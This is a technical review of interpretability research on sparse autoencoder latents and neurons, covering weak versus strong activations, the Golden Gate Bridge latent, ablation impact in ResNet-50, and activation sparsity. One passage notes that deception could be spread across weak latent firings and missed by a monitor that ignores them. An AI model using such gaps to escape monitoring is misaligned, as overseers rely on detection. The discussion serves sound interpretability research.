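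Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they picked easy cases. They studied this latent and three others, for Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits), because simple programs can recognise all four. Text about fantasy games would be much harder to recognise. Even so, the correlation between latent and program ranged from 0.8 for DNA to 0.38 for base64. They attribute the low base64 figure mostly to the program, which also accepted strings of hexadecimal digits that a different latent responds to.

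### Ratings across the activation range

To find out how typical these latents were, Bricken and colleagues had coauthor Adam Jermyn rate a larger sample of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. They first excluded 168 latents that fired on none of 100 million examples and 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million.

Bricken and colleagues divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals between zero and its maximum and sampled evenly from them. Jermyn formed a hypothesis about the whole unit and rated how well each interval fitted it. The rating also reflected his confidence, the specificity of the hypothesis and whether it explained the output tokens that the unit promoted. He rated 412 intervals from 162 units. The median latent scored 12, and Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, though they called this threshold very subjective.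 The median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis.

The hypotheses fitted intervals with higher activations better than those with lower activations, so the decline in fit as activation falls is not limited to the four easy cases.

Equal intervals correct for looking only at a unit's strongest examples, but they still give strong firings far more weight than their share of the total. The invented unit from the first section fires 950 times at 0.5 and 50 times at 8. All its weak firings would fall in the lowest interval and all its strong ones in the highest. A sample drawn evenly from these two intervals would be half strong firings, although 95% of the unit's firings are weak. A median over intervals describes the activation range well but is a poor guide to a typical firing.

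### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

Templeton and colleagues looked at activation levels in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model that Anthropic released in 2024. One of the 34 million latents in their largest autoencoder fires most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. No simple program can recognise every reference to a bridge, so they asked another language model, Claude 3 Opus, to judge how well the description "Golden Gate Bridge" fitted the text at each firing. Opus used this scale:

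| Score | Relation between the description and the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | Only vaguely related, or related to a part of the passage away from the active token |
| 2 | Loosely related to the active token, or related to the text near it |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the active token |

Opus scored roughly 1,000 non-zero activations, and the researchers checked some of the scores by hand. It rated the text behind strong activations as highly consistent with the description, and its scores fell as activation fell. The weaker activations occurred on text about other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions, and on text with no apparent connection to the bridge.

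The same thing happened with three other latents that Templeton and colleagues chose for their straightforward meanings. When these latents fired weakly, the text could be only remotely related to their meaning. For example, a latent for transport infrastructure fired strongly on trains, ferries and tunnels, and weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts. Randomly chosen latents were still significantly more specific, on the same scale, than randomly chosen neurons from the preceding layer.

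The scale measures only specificity, because Opus rated only text on which the latent was active. As a basic check of sensitivity, Templeton and colleagues ran the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article through the model in several languages, after removing any English in parentheses. The bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent on every version. The check covers only sentences entirely about the bridge, so it doesn't show how often the latent fails to activate on a passing mention.

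### Is it a Golden Gate Bridge latent?

In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a researcher who posts as Robert_AIZI, and whose team had trained sparse autoencoders, objected to naming the latent after the Golden Gate Bridge. He compared it to calling water "the drowning liquid". He estimated from the published histogram that at least 90% of the latent's firings, and possibly 99%, belong to a large group of weak activations, and the rest to a small group of strong ones that are about the bridge. He argued that, by Anthropic's own scale, the bridge is irrelevant to the median token on which the latent is active.

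He also thought that Anthropic's presentation hid the problem. It named and illustrated latents by their strongest examples, and it showed the rest of the range in evenly spaced intervals without giving the share of firings in each. Templeton and colleagues set the bridge latent to ten times its maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Robert_AIZI pointed out that they had not tried a tenth of the maximum.

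Whether this matters depends on how the latent is used. Someone who steers a model by forcing a latent to a very high value needs only its strongest activations to match the intended concept. Robert_AIZI gave the example of an alarm that shuts a model down when a latent for errors in code fires too often, which would go off on a great deal of text with no errors. A higher cut-off would reduce the false alarms but miss some real errors.

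One reply is that firings should count in proportion to their activation, as in the plot for Arabic script. How far this rescues the name depends on how much stronger the strong group is. If a fraction *q* of firings is about the bridge and those firings are *r* times as strong as the others, the bridge supplies half of the total when

$$r = \left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{1/p}$$

with *p* = 1 for activation and *p* = 2 for squared activation. Robert_AIZI's two estimates lead to very different requirements:

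| Weak and strong firings | Ratio needed for half of the activation | Ratio needed for half of the squared activation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 9 | 3 |
| 99% and 1% | 99 | about 10 |

If strong firings are about ten times as strong as weak ones, the bridge accounts for just over half of the latent's activation with a 90/10 split but only about 9% with a 99/1 split. Weighting by activation doesn't settle the dispute by itself, because the result depends on which split is right, and both are estimates made by reading a chart by eye.

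Templeton and colleagues were not too concerned that weak activations scored low, because they expected very weak activations to mean little and the largest ones to affect the model's behaviour most. They also observed that rounding weak activations down to zero could improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error.

One objection to ignoring weak firings is that other computations may use them. Suppose a unit in a later layer combines the bridge latent with a latent for positive sentiment. Someone who understands only the bridge latent's strong activations can explain the later unit when the text is about the bridge, but not when a weak activation of the bridge latent helps push the later unit over its threshold. A property such as deception might also be spread over weak activations of several latents, none of them named for it, and a monitor that ignored weak firings would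 miss it.

Weak firings can also add up, even if each would look negligible on its own latent's plot. In each of Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average. Suppose that on one token a single latent has an activation of 10 and 200 others have an activation of 1, and that the latents' directions all have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The strong latent contributes 100 to the squared length of the reconstruction, and the weak ones together contribute 200.

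Experiments on GPT-2, an older language model, suggest that some small disturbances to a network's activations barely affect its predictions. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, an interim research report, describes moving a real activation vector in a random direction and measuring the change in the model's predictions. The predictions hardly changed at first, whereas they changed immediately when the starting point was a random vector. A single weak, spurious firing therefore plausibly has little effect. However, moving towards another real activation vector had more effect than moving in a random direction, so weak firings that carry real information may affect the predictions more.

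Templeton and colleagues' experiments are evidence that the code-error latent does what its name describes. When the model was given correct code, setting the latent to three times its maximum made the model invent an error message. When the code was faulty, setting the latent to minus five times its maximum made the model give the output that the code would have produced without the fault. But both values are far outside the latent's normal range, so the experiments don't show what its weak activations do.

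### Why a unit might fire weakly

Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons why specificity falls with activation. Each predicts something different about the weak firings:

| Explanation | What weak firings should look like | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Activation tracks how likely the concept is to be present | Ambiguous text, with the concept present more often as activation rises | Add words that settle the ambiguity and see whether activation jumps or drops to zero |
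| Activation tracks how central an example is | Related things, such as other bridges | Write texts at graded distances from the concept and compare activations |
| Overlapping directions interfere | Unrelated text in which a feature with an overlapping direction is strong | Remove the other feature from the activation vector |
| The autoencoder has learned a faulty direction or threshold | Text that changes when another autoencoder is trained | Retrain on the same activations |
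| The label is wrong | Text that fits a different description | Write a new description from the whole range and test it on new examples |

The Arabic latent fits the first explanation to some extent, since the share of Arabic rises with activation. A token's script can be ambiguous because Arabic characters often take up two tokens, and the second can also form part of a character in another script, so the model sometimes has to rely on context to identify the script. But the rising share is weak evidence, because every explanation in the table is compatible with it.

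Related concepts account for some weak firings. The bridge latent appears to respond weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, and the Hebrew latent in the one-layer model responds weakly to other non-Latin scripts. But related concepts can't account for every weak firing. If the bridge latent's median firing really scores 0, the text at that point isn't about any landmark.

Interference would produce just such unrelated firings. *Circuits Updates* suggested that researchers might want to define linear representations so that a feature's intensity is readable only up to some noise. A rough calculation shows how large the noise could be. If *k* other features are active at strength *a* along random directions in an *n*-dimensional space, the reading along an unrelated direction is typically off by about

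$$a\sqrt{k/n}$$

With 20 features active at strength 10 in a layer of 512 neurons, the interference comes to about 2. That is enough to hide a genuine activation of 1, but not one of 10. The real figure may be lower because networks don't arrange their features at random, but interference would still produce the pattern of clean strong firings and noisy weak ones.

A slightly misdirected latent would produce nearly the same pattern. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a latent at a small angle to the correct feature could behave inconsistently at low activations. At an angle of 10 degrees, the latent picks up 98% of the correct feature's strength, but also 17% of the strength of any feature in the direction of the tilt. Removing that other feature would stop the spurious firing whether the fault lay in the network or in the autoencoder, so the removal test can't distinguish between them.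 Retraining the autoencoder on the same network would be more informative, because interference within the network should persist, while an accidental tilt should change.

Bricken and colleagues ran a similar test. They trained a second language model on the same data from a different random start, trained an autoencoder on it, and found a matching Arabic latent whose activations correlated at 0.91 with the original's. The new latent was more specific to Arabic at activations between 0 and 1. At least some of the original's off-topic firing is therefore an accident of training, unnecessary for detecting Arabic. Because both the model and the autoencoder had changed, either could be responsible for the difference.

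The DNA latent seemed unspecific at low activations largely because the program used to recognise DNA mislabelled some text. At these activations, the latent often fired on text that the program did not classify as DNA. Bricken and colleagues read a grid of random examples and found that the latent had fired correctly in all but two of these cases. The program accepted only unbroken strings of the letters A, T, C and G, so it rejected "TGG AGT" because of the space. The latent also fired on the characters that conventionally come just before a sequence, and removing it there made the model worse at predicting the sequence that followed.

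The evidence supports different explanations of weak firings for different latents, and more than one could apply to the same latent. Naming a latent after its strong firings misses part of the representation only if the weak firings carry separate information. If they are noise, the name leaves out nothing the network uses, and if they reflect a broader concept, a better description could cover them.

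### Units whose meaning changes with activation

Some studies start from the idea that different parts of a unit's activation range have different meanings. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded neuron activations in several language models on labelled texts, such as news stories about world affairs, sport, business or science and technology. A neuron's activations on each topic formed a roughly bell-shaped curve. In Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, at least 91% of neurons had activations close to a normal distribution on every dataset. Among the neurons with the highest activations, the curves for different topics often had different centres and limited overlap.

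These neurons are coordinates of a hidden state, which can take positive and negative values, so low activation here means the low end of a range rather than a value near zero. One neuron in Llama was mainly associated with science and technology. Texts near the middle of its range were about microprocessors. Texts near the top also involved business, such as one about pricing plans for Wi-Fi, and texts near the bottom also involved sport or world affairs, such as one about a gene that helped animals run for hours. Someone who named this neuron after its strongest examples would miss its main association. However, only three texts are shown at each level, so the example illustrates the idea but is not strong evidence for it.

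Haider and colleagues assign each concept a range around its average activation *μ*, with a width that depends on the standard deviation *σ*:

$$[\mu - \tau\sigma,\; \mu + \tau\sigma]$$

They then suppress a neuron only when its activation falls within the range for the concept they want to remove. Compared with suppressing the neuron completely, this reduces the damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points, or 14 in Llama. This is evidence that a neuron's activation level carries information that is lost when the neuron is given a single label.

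However, one concept's range can also contain many of another concept's activations. Fereidouni and colleagues, who tested the same method, set *τ* to 2.5. With that setting, if two concepts have equally wide bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart, the first concept's range contains about 69% of the second's activations. At three standard deviations it contains 31%, and at five it contains less than 1%. Haider and colleagues also found substantial overlap between concepts in the early layers of GPT-2, and distinct curves emerged only from about the fifth or sixth layer.

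Fereidouni and colleagues found the same variety in autoencoder latents. Some latents had clearly separate curves for different topics, and others had curves that coincided. In place of a fixed range, they calculated how likely each concept *c*ᵢ is, given the activation *x*:

$$\pi_i(x) = \frac{f(x\mid c_i)}{\sum_m f(x\mid c_m)}$$

Here *f*(*x* | *c*) is how common activation *x* is on texts with concept *c*. To remove concept *c*ᵢ, they multiplied the activation by 1 − *π*ᵢ(*x*), which shrank values typical of that concept alone almost to zero and changed values shared with other concepts less. They left activations more than 2.5 standard deviations from the concept's average unchanged.

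The researchers judged an intervention by how much more it hurt the model's accuracy or confidence on the target concept than on the others. With this graded method, intervening on latents was better than intervening on neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. With complete suppression, it was better in only 19. If each latent responded to one of these concepts and nothing else, switching it off completely should also have been precise. The selection method may explain part of this result, because choosing the latents with the highest average activation on each concept favours latents that are strongly active on almost any text.

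Their formula also treats all the concepts as equally common, which can make ranges look much more specific to one concept than they would be in ordinary text. For example, Arabic accounts for 0.13% of all tokens but 25% of those on which the Arabic latent is barely active. A barely active value is therefore about 256 times as common on Arabic tokens as on others. If Arabic and other text were equally common, the formula would give a probability above 99% that a token with such a value is Arabic, compared with the true share of 25%. A range learned from balanced data should therefore produce many more false positives for rare concepts when applied to ordinary text.

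### Cutting off weak firing

If weak firings are mostly noise, the autoencoder could simply remove them. With the ReLU encoder described earlier, the only way to silence a spurious activation is to lower the bias, which weakens genuine activations as well. Suppose a concept produces a value of 8 before the ReLU and interference produces 0.5. Lowering the bias by 1 turns these into 7 and 0. An alternative called JumpReLU, used in the Gemma autoencoders that Fereidouni and colleagues tested, has a separate threshold *θ* for each latent:

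$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 1, the 0.5 becomes 0 and the 8 stays at 8. Any genuine activation below the threshold also becomes 0.

Another function, TopK, keeps the *k* highest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. The cut-off therefore varies from token to token, and a weak activation can survive wherever few latents are strong. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a TopK latent in SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. It fired inside Python documentation strings in the top 70% of its activation range, and in a wide variety of other text below that. This latent keeps its main meaning over more of its range than the bridge latent does, but limiting the number of active latents did not make its weak activations specific to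 documentation strings.

Quirke and colleagues removed activation strength altogether by setting every latent that TopK selected to exactly 1. They applied this mainly to transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but predict the output of part of the network from that part's input. They scored the latents' interpretability automatically, using examples spread over ten levels of activation.

In the small model, binary latents scored as well as ordinary ones or better when all latents had equal weight. Weighting latents by how often they fired removed this advantage, and ordinary latents often scored higher. In one layer, the most frequent binary latents fired on more than half of all tokens and had no discernible meaning, while no ordinary latent fired on more than 10%. Replacing the network's own activations with the binary version also harmed its predictions more than replacing them with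 the ordinary version.

Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information usually held in weak activations had moved into these dense latents, though they did not trace the move. If it did move, weak activations can't be mere noise, because training would not have preserved noise in another form. But the dense latents could instead be encoding the intensity of each concept, which a binary latent can't represent.

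In the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, by contrast, binary latents still scored higher after weighting by frequency, at 0.80 against 0.66 on a test of whether a highlighted token activates the latent. This result comes from one training run, compared with three for the small model. Even a description with perfect scores on such tests can be inaccurate. One binary latent scored perfectly with the description "the verb 'search' or its variants", but it was inactive on several occurrences of those words. The test missed them because it drew its inactive examples at random, and random text seldom contains the word.

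## How much of a unit's effect on the output comes from its strongest firing

Strong activations usually have the clearest meaning, and Templeton and colleagues expected the largest ones to affect a model's behaviour most. Ablation can test this. Oikarinen and Weng removed each channel of an image network in turn and measured how much of the channel's effect came from the images that activate it most. The effect per image was largest for these images, but there were so few of them that they accounted for little of the total.

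### Top impact in ResNet-50

ResNet-50 sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. Oikarinen and Weng used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and compared the network's output on each image, *f*(*x*), with its output when channel *k* was set to zero, *f*₋ₖ(*x*). If *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *L* is the loss, the channel's contributions on an image *x* with label *y* are

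$$\Delta \mathrm{Acc}_k(x,y) = \frac{c(f(x),y) - c(f_{-k}(x),y)}{\sum_j c(f(x_j),y_j)}, \qquad \Delta L_k(x,y) = \frac{L(f(x),y) - L(f_{-k}(x),y)}{\sum_j L(f(x_j),y_j)}$$

The impact *I*ₖ is half the difference between them, as in the first section. An image adds to the accuracy term only if removing the channel changes whether the answer is right, but it adds to the loss term whenever the removal changes the probability of the correct class.

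They then ranked the images by the channel's mean activation and calculated its top impact, the share of total absolute impact that comes from the strongest images. The table shows averages over channels. The last column is the overall figure divided by the share of images, so an even spread would give 1.

| Strongest images | Number | First layer | Last group of layers | All channels | Ratio to an even spread |
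|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% | 15 | 0.054% | 0.319% | 0.258% | 8.6 |
| Top 0.2% | 100 | 0.319% | 2.007% | 1.522% | 7.6 |
| Top 2% | 1,000 | 2.743% | 13.59% | 10.22% | 5.1 |
| Top 10% | 5,000 | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% | 3.1 |
| Top 50% | 25,000 | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% | 1.5 |

An image in the top 0.2% has, on average, about 17 times the impact of an image in the bottom half. But the bottom half contains 250 times as many images, so its total impact is about 15 times as large.

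The concentration grows with depth. In the first layer, the top 10% of images account for 12.4% of the impact, barely more than the 10% expected from an even split. In the last group of layers, they account for 39.4%. The overall average mostly reflects the later layers, because 2,048 of the 3,904 channels are in the last group.

These figures are a problem for methods that describe a channel from its strongest images, because those images account for little of its impact. Oikarinen and Weng point out that MILAN, one such method, uses the top 15 images, which account for about 0.25% of the channel's impact. Their own earlier method, CLIP-Dissect, uses the top 100, which account for 1.5%. Network Dissection's 0.5% threshold applies to positions within images, so it has no exact counterpart in the table, but it has a similar problem.

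### Checking the measure

A low share for the strongest images doesn't by itself show that weak firings play a separate role. Suppose a channel's effect is exactly proportional to its activation, and its activations follow an exponential distribution, a simple curve in which strong values are rare. The top fraction *β* of images would then supply

$$\beta\,(1-\ln\beta)$$

of the total effect. For the five rows of the table, this comes to 0.27%, 1.4%, 9.8%, 33% and 85%, which is close to the measured averages for all channels. Real channels needn't have exponential activations, so the match may be partly luck. Still, the results are about what one would expect if weak firings simply did less of the same thing as strong ones.

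The measure also does not separate one concept from another. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so the top 100 images can cover only two complete classes. More than a hundred of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds. A channel that responded only to dogs would have over 5,000 relevant images, and its top 100 would account for a small share of its impact even though the label "dog" described all of it. The top 10% of images is a fairer test for a concept this broad, but in the last layers about 60% of the impact still comes from images outside that group.

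Taking absolute values can also make many small changes outweigh a few large ones. For example, removing a channel might lower the network's performance by one unit on each of the channel's 100 strongest images. On the other 49,900 images, it might lower performance by a tenth of a unit half the time and raise it by a tenth of a unit the other half. The 100 strongest images would then account for only 2% of the absolute impact, the same as the average in the last group of layers. But the small changes cancel, so the channel's whole net benefit would come from those 100 images.

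The appropriate total depends on what needs explaining. A total that ignores sign suits explaining why the network gave a particular answer, because a small change on one image still matters when a change on another image cancels it. A signed total would be more informative for explaining how the channel makes the network more accurate, though the share from images where the channel fires strongly could then exceed 100% if weak firings did more harm than good.

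The accuracy term also adds noise, because a tiny change can turn a right answer into a wrong one when two classes are nearly tied. That error counts as much as a rise in loss larger than the network's average loss per image. Some of the impact on weakly activating images may therefore come from near-ties that almost any disturbance would have changed.

Setting a channel to zero may also produce activations that the network rarely encounters. If a channel has a similar value on every image, it can act as a constant input to later layers. Zeroing the channel removes that constant and disturbs the network's processing of every image about equally, so the impact looks evenly spread even though the channel's variation carries little information. This could explain some of the even spread in the first layer. Replacing the channel with its average value would avoid the problem, but images with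 average activation would then necessarily show no effect.

Another option is to replace a unit's value with values it takes on other inputs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks latents this way in language models. One version replaces the value at every token. A second replaces it only where the latent already fires, and only with non-zero values, so it tests whether the strength of a firing matters, separately from whether the latent fires. Applying the second version to ResNet-50's channels would help show how much of the top-impact result depends on zeroing.

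### Masking one range of activations at a time

An earlier experiment on image networks approached the question differently. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest. They masked one range at a time and counted how often the network changed its prediction:

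| Masked activations | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| Range 1 (weakest) | 9.7% |
| Range 2 | 12.9% |
| Range 3 | 12.3% |
| Range 4 | 11.6% |
| Range 5 (strongest) | 13.8% |
| Top 0.5% only | 12.9% |

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) explains the reasoning behind the test. If the network recognised a concept only by a unit's highest activations, masking those should change many more predictions than masking lower ones. It doesn't, so the network also uses lower activations.

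This is consistent with Oikarinen and Weng's claim that weak activations matter in total. But the table doesn't adjust for the number of activations in each range. Masking strong activations changes slightly more predictions than masking weak ones, so if strong activations are much rarer, as they usually are, each one has a larger effect on average.

La Rosa and colleagues call activations in the weakest range unspecialised, because the labels that fit them best are often default ones that many neurons share, such as "sky or blue". Masking these activations still changed 9.7% of predictions. Activations can affect the output without corresponding to anything specific, so a large effect from weak firings is not evidence that a unit represents a second concept.

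### Removing weak activations from language models

Language models provide evidence on both sides. The most striking case for looking beyond strong positive activations comes from Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*. A neuron's pre-activation is its value before the layer applies a function such as ReLU. Many recent language models use a smoother function, SiLU:

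$$\mathrm{SiLU}(a) = \frac{a}{1+e^{-a}}$$

When *a* is negative, the result lies between about −0.28 and 0. Researchers who name neurons after their highest values tend to treat this region as inactive. But in models such as Llama, the layer multiplies the result by a second number, so even a small negative value can contribute substantially.

Kong and colleagues set negative pre-activations to zero in the neurons whose pre-activations were furthest from a bell-shaped distribution. Changing 2% of the neurons in each layer this way doubled perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Changing 5% doubled it in Qwen3 8B. Doubling perplexity raises the average loss per token by ln 2, or about 0.69. The same change to randomly chosen neurons did much less damage.

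They then examined what the selected neurons do. As a control, they altered the negative values of the most bell-shaped neurons until perplexity rose as much as it did when they altered the top 1%. This took about 20% of the neurons in Qwen, 35% in Llama and 50% in Mistral. Only the 1% intervention greatly reduced the models' ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In Llama, errors on eight tests of other abilities rose more with the control (about 11 percentage points) than with the 1% intervention (about 4). A description based on these neurons' highest activations would therefore miss much of what they contribute to grammar.

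The result is strong evidence about a small, deliberately chosen group of neurons. The random controls suggest that negative values matter much less in a typical neuron. "Negative" also doesn't quite mean "weak" here, because the distinctive structure of these neurons' negative values is what makes the group unusual.

Research on making language models faster suggests that the models depend little on their smallest activations. Setting an activation to zero lets a computer skip the calculations that use it. In *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024) set the 40–50% of activations with the smallest absolute values to zero throughout models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Performance fell only slightly.

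Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, tested how many activations can be set to zero before a model's performance drops. In each activation vector, they kept the fewest entries whose absolute values add up to a chosen share of the total and set the rest to zero. If the entries are 10, 5, 3, 1 and 1 and the share is 90%, the first three are kept and the last two become zero, a sparsity of 40%. They defined critical sparsity as the highest sparsity at which a model keeps at least 99% of its original performance. Critical sparsity tended to rise with model size and was generally highest for the vector inside each feedforward block, where individual neurons are usually studied.

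*Prox* (2026) cites a result from this line of work in which Gemma-3-12B kept about 99% of its accuracy with 78.77% of activations set to zero. *Prox* also found that sparsification greatly increased the same model's perplexity. A model can stay accurate on a test with a few possible answers while getting worse at predicting ordinary text, so a 1% loss of accuracy doesn't mean that the discarded activations had only 1% of the effect on the output.

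Oikarinen and Weng judge whether an activation is weak by comparing it with the same channel's activations on other images, while Szatkowski and colleagues compare it with other neurons' activations on the same token. A neuron that peaks at 100 may reach only 10 on a given token and still be the most active in its layer. Szatkowski and colleagues' method would keep that activation, even though it would count as weak in a study of that neuron alone. The method would also keep large negative entries, which Kong and colleagues' intervention can remove. Models can therefore tolerate losing most small entries and still depend on activations far from a neuron's maximum.

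The range-based suppression that Haider and colleagues tested is more direct evidence about single neurons. It spared other concepts, so the activations outside the suppressed range had some effect on the output. But the researchers selected ranges by concept and didn't measure what share of a neuron's effect came from its strongest activations.

Removing an autoencoder's weak latent activations is another way to test whether they carry signal or noise. If they only help to copy noise in the layer, removing them should worsen the reconstruction but not the model's predictions. In informal tests on a small Pythia model, removing them worsened both, which suggests that at least some of them carry information the model uses.

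### The most active latents and the most influential ones

The comparison so far has been between strong and weak firings of the same unit. A researcher trying to explain one output can examine only a few latents and must choose them from the hundreds that may be active at once. The obvious shortcut is to start with the most active ones.

Templeton and colleagues tested the shortcut on Claude 3 Sonnet with a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The model has to connect Bryant to Los Angeles, Los Angeles to California, and California to Sacramento. The researchers ablated latents and measured the change in the score of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany", the next most likely state capital. The five latents with the largest effects responded to Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles, and Bryant's team, the Lakers.

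Some of these latents would have been hard to find by activation. The Lakers latent ranked 70th by how active it was across the prompt, the California latent 97th and the Los Angeles latent 162nd. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest ablation effects.

Attribution did much better. It multiplies a latent's activation by an estimate of how sensitive the output is to that latent. If *z*ᵢ is the activation, **d**ᵢ the latent's direction and *m* the difference between the scores of the two answers, then

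$$\text{attribution}_i = z_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\, m)$$

The gradient, ∇ₓ*m*, is the rate at which *m* changes as the activation vector **x** moves in each direction. A latent's attribution score depends on both how active it is and how sensitive the output is to its direction, so a highly active latent can score near zero and a weakly active one can score highly. Eight of the ten latents with the highest attribution were among the ten with the largest ablation effects.

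This agreement is partly built in, because attribution would exactly equal the effect of setting the latent to zero if the rest of the model were linear. The overlap of eight out of ten therefore mainly shows that a linear approximation works well on this prompt. Activation is also of some use as a guide. With at least 162 active latents, two unrelated top-ten lists would share fewer than one latent on average, but these shared three.

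Templeton and colleagues describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked. With other comparison answers, both methods could pick out latents broadly related to trivia questions or places. On some other prompts, the most influential latents mainly represented the input or the output, and there were no interesting intermediate steps among them. As a check, Templeton and colleagues changed the question to ask about the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Bryant and Lakers latents again had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect. A latent's influence therefore depends on the question as well as on how strongly the latent fires.

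Broader comparisons also find that the most active latents often aren't the ones with the most estimated influence on the output. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) ranked latents by activation alone and by a score that also uses the output's gradient. On average, only 18.06% of the top latents by activation were also top latents by the second score. Because that score relies on gradients, the comparison doesn't measure how the output changes when either group is removed.

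*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared these scores with interventions in GPT-2, two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, it took the ten latents with the highest activations and steered the model slightly along their directions. The typical activation was more than 100 times as large as the measured effect per unit of steering. Activation is a very poor estimate of the size of an effect, though it could still rank latents correctly. The comparison also showed that probes that read only the last token can miss latents that fire only on earlier tokens but still influence the answer.

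### Describing the whole activation range

If much of a unit's effect comes from ordinary activations, a description needs to cover those as well. Oikarinen and Weng propose linear explanations, which describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. The predicted activation on an image *x* is

$$s(x) = w_1 P(c_1\mid x) + w_2 P(c_2\mid x) + \dots + w_m P(c_m\mid x)$$

where *P*(*c*ᵢ | *x*) is the probability that concept *c*ᵢ is present. The probabilities come either from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that judges how well a phrase fits an image. The method fits the weights to a large sample of images, whatever their activation. It then builds a short list of at most ten concepts, adding one only if it improves the correlation between predicted and real activations by more than 0.02.

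Neuron 136 in the last group of ResNet-50's layers activates most strongly on snow and skiing, and its explanation begins with snowmobile (weight 2.78), ski (2.60) and sled (1.97). At lower activations, it responds mostly to dog-like animals, which methods based on the strongest images miss. The two roles may be partly related, since ImageNet has a class for dog sleds. Neuron 140 responds to birds throughout its activation range, but to different kinds at different strengths.

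To test the descriptions, Oikarinen and Weng had a different SigLIP model predict activations on new images from the description alone. These are the average correlations with the real activations, for neurons near the end of each network:

| Network | CLIP-Dissect | Linear explanation | Average number of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 4.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 4.3 |
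| VGG-16 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 6.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.5 |

CLIP-Dissect gives each neuron only one concept, so some of the gain could come from longer descriptions. Length doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the scores in the last two rows at least doubled with fewer than two concepts per neuron on average. Using closely related models as the explainer and the predictor also raised the scores somewhat. With a predictor from another family, the correlation for ResNet-50 fell to 0.30, still well above CLIP-Dissect's 0.17.

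A correlation of 0.38 is an improvement, but it corresponds to only about 14% of the variance in a neuron's activation. The effect on the output is harder still to reproduce. Oikarinen and Weng replaced each neuron's real activation with the predicted one and measured how far the loss on each image moved from its original value:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\sum |L_{\text{predicted}} - L_{\text{original}}|}{\sum |L_{\text{average}} - L_{\text{original}}|}$$

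The denominator uses the neuron's average activation on every image. A score of 0 means that the description does no better than this average, and 1 means that it reproduces the neuron's effect perfectly. In the last group of ResNet-50's layers, linear explanations, which cover the whole range of activations, scored 0.073, more than three times CLIP-Dissect's 0.022. They still left over 90% of the disturbance in place.

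Oikarinen and Weng give three possible reasons: the descriptions are too crude, the model that predicts activations from them is too weak, or the neurons have no simple description. They think the third explains much of the difficulty, and suggest applying the method to autoencoder latents instead.

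## How much of a layer's variance sparse features reconstruct

Researchers usually measure how much of a layer an autoencoder's latents capture together by the share of the layer's variance that its reconstruction reproduces. Ablating one unit at a time doesn't measure this, because it shows only what that unit does. Published values range from below 60% to more than 99.9%. Much of that spread comes from differences between networks and in how researchers calculate the score, so a higher value doesn't necessarily mean the latents capture more of the representation.

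### Two definitions

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the autoencoder's squared error with the error from guessing the dataset mean, **x̄**, for every token:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_x |\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}|^2}{\sum_x |\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}|^2}$$

An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, 1 means the autoencoder does no better than predicting the mean, and a value above 1 means it does worse. The share of variance explained is 1 − FVU.

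Because both sums run over all *N* tokens, this is a ratio of averages. Some software calculates the ratio for each token first and then averages the ratios:

$$\mathrm{FVU}' = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \frac{|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}|^2}{|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}|^2}$$

The two definitions can give quite different results when a few tokens lie far from the mean. Suppose 99 tokens each have a squared distance of 100 from the mean and a squared error of 20, and one more token has a squared distance of 1,000,000 and a squared error of 100. The ratio of averages is 2,080/1,009,900, so the autoencoder explains 99.8% of the variance. The average of ratios is about 0.198, so it explains only 80.2%. The scores differ because the distant token accounts for about 99% of the total squared distance but is only one of the 100 tokens weighted equally in the average of ratios.

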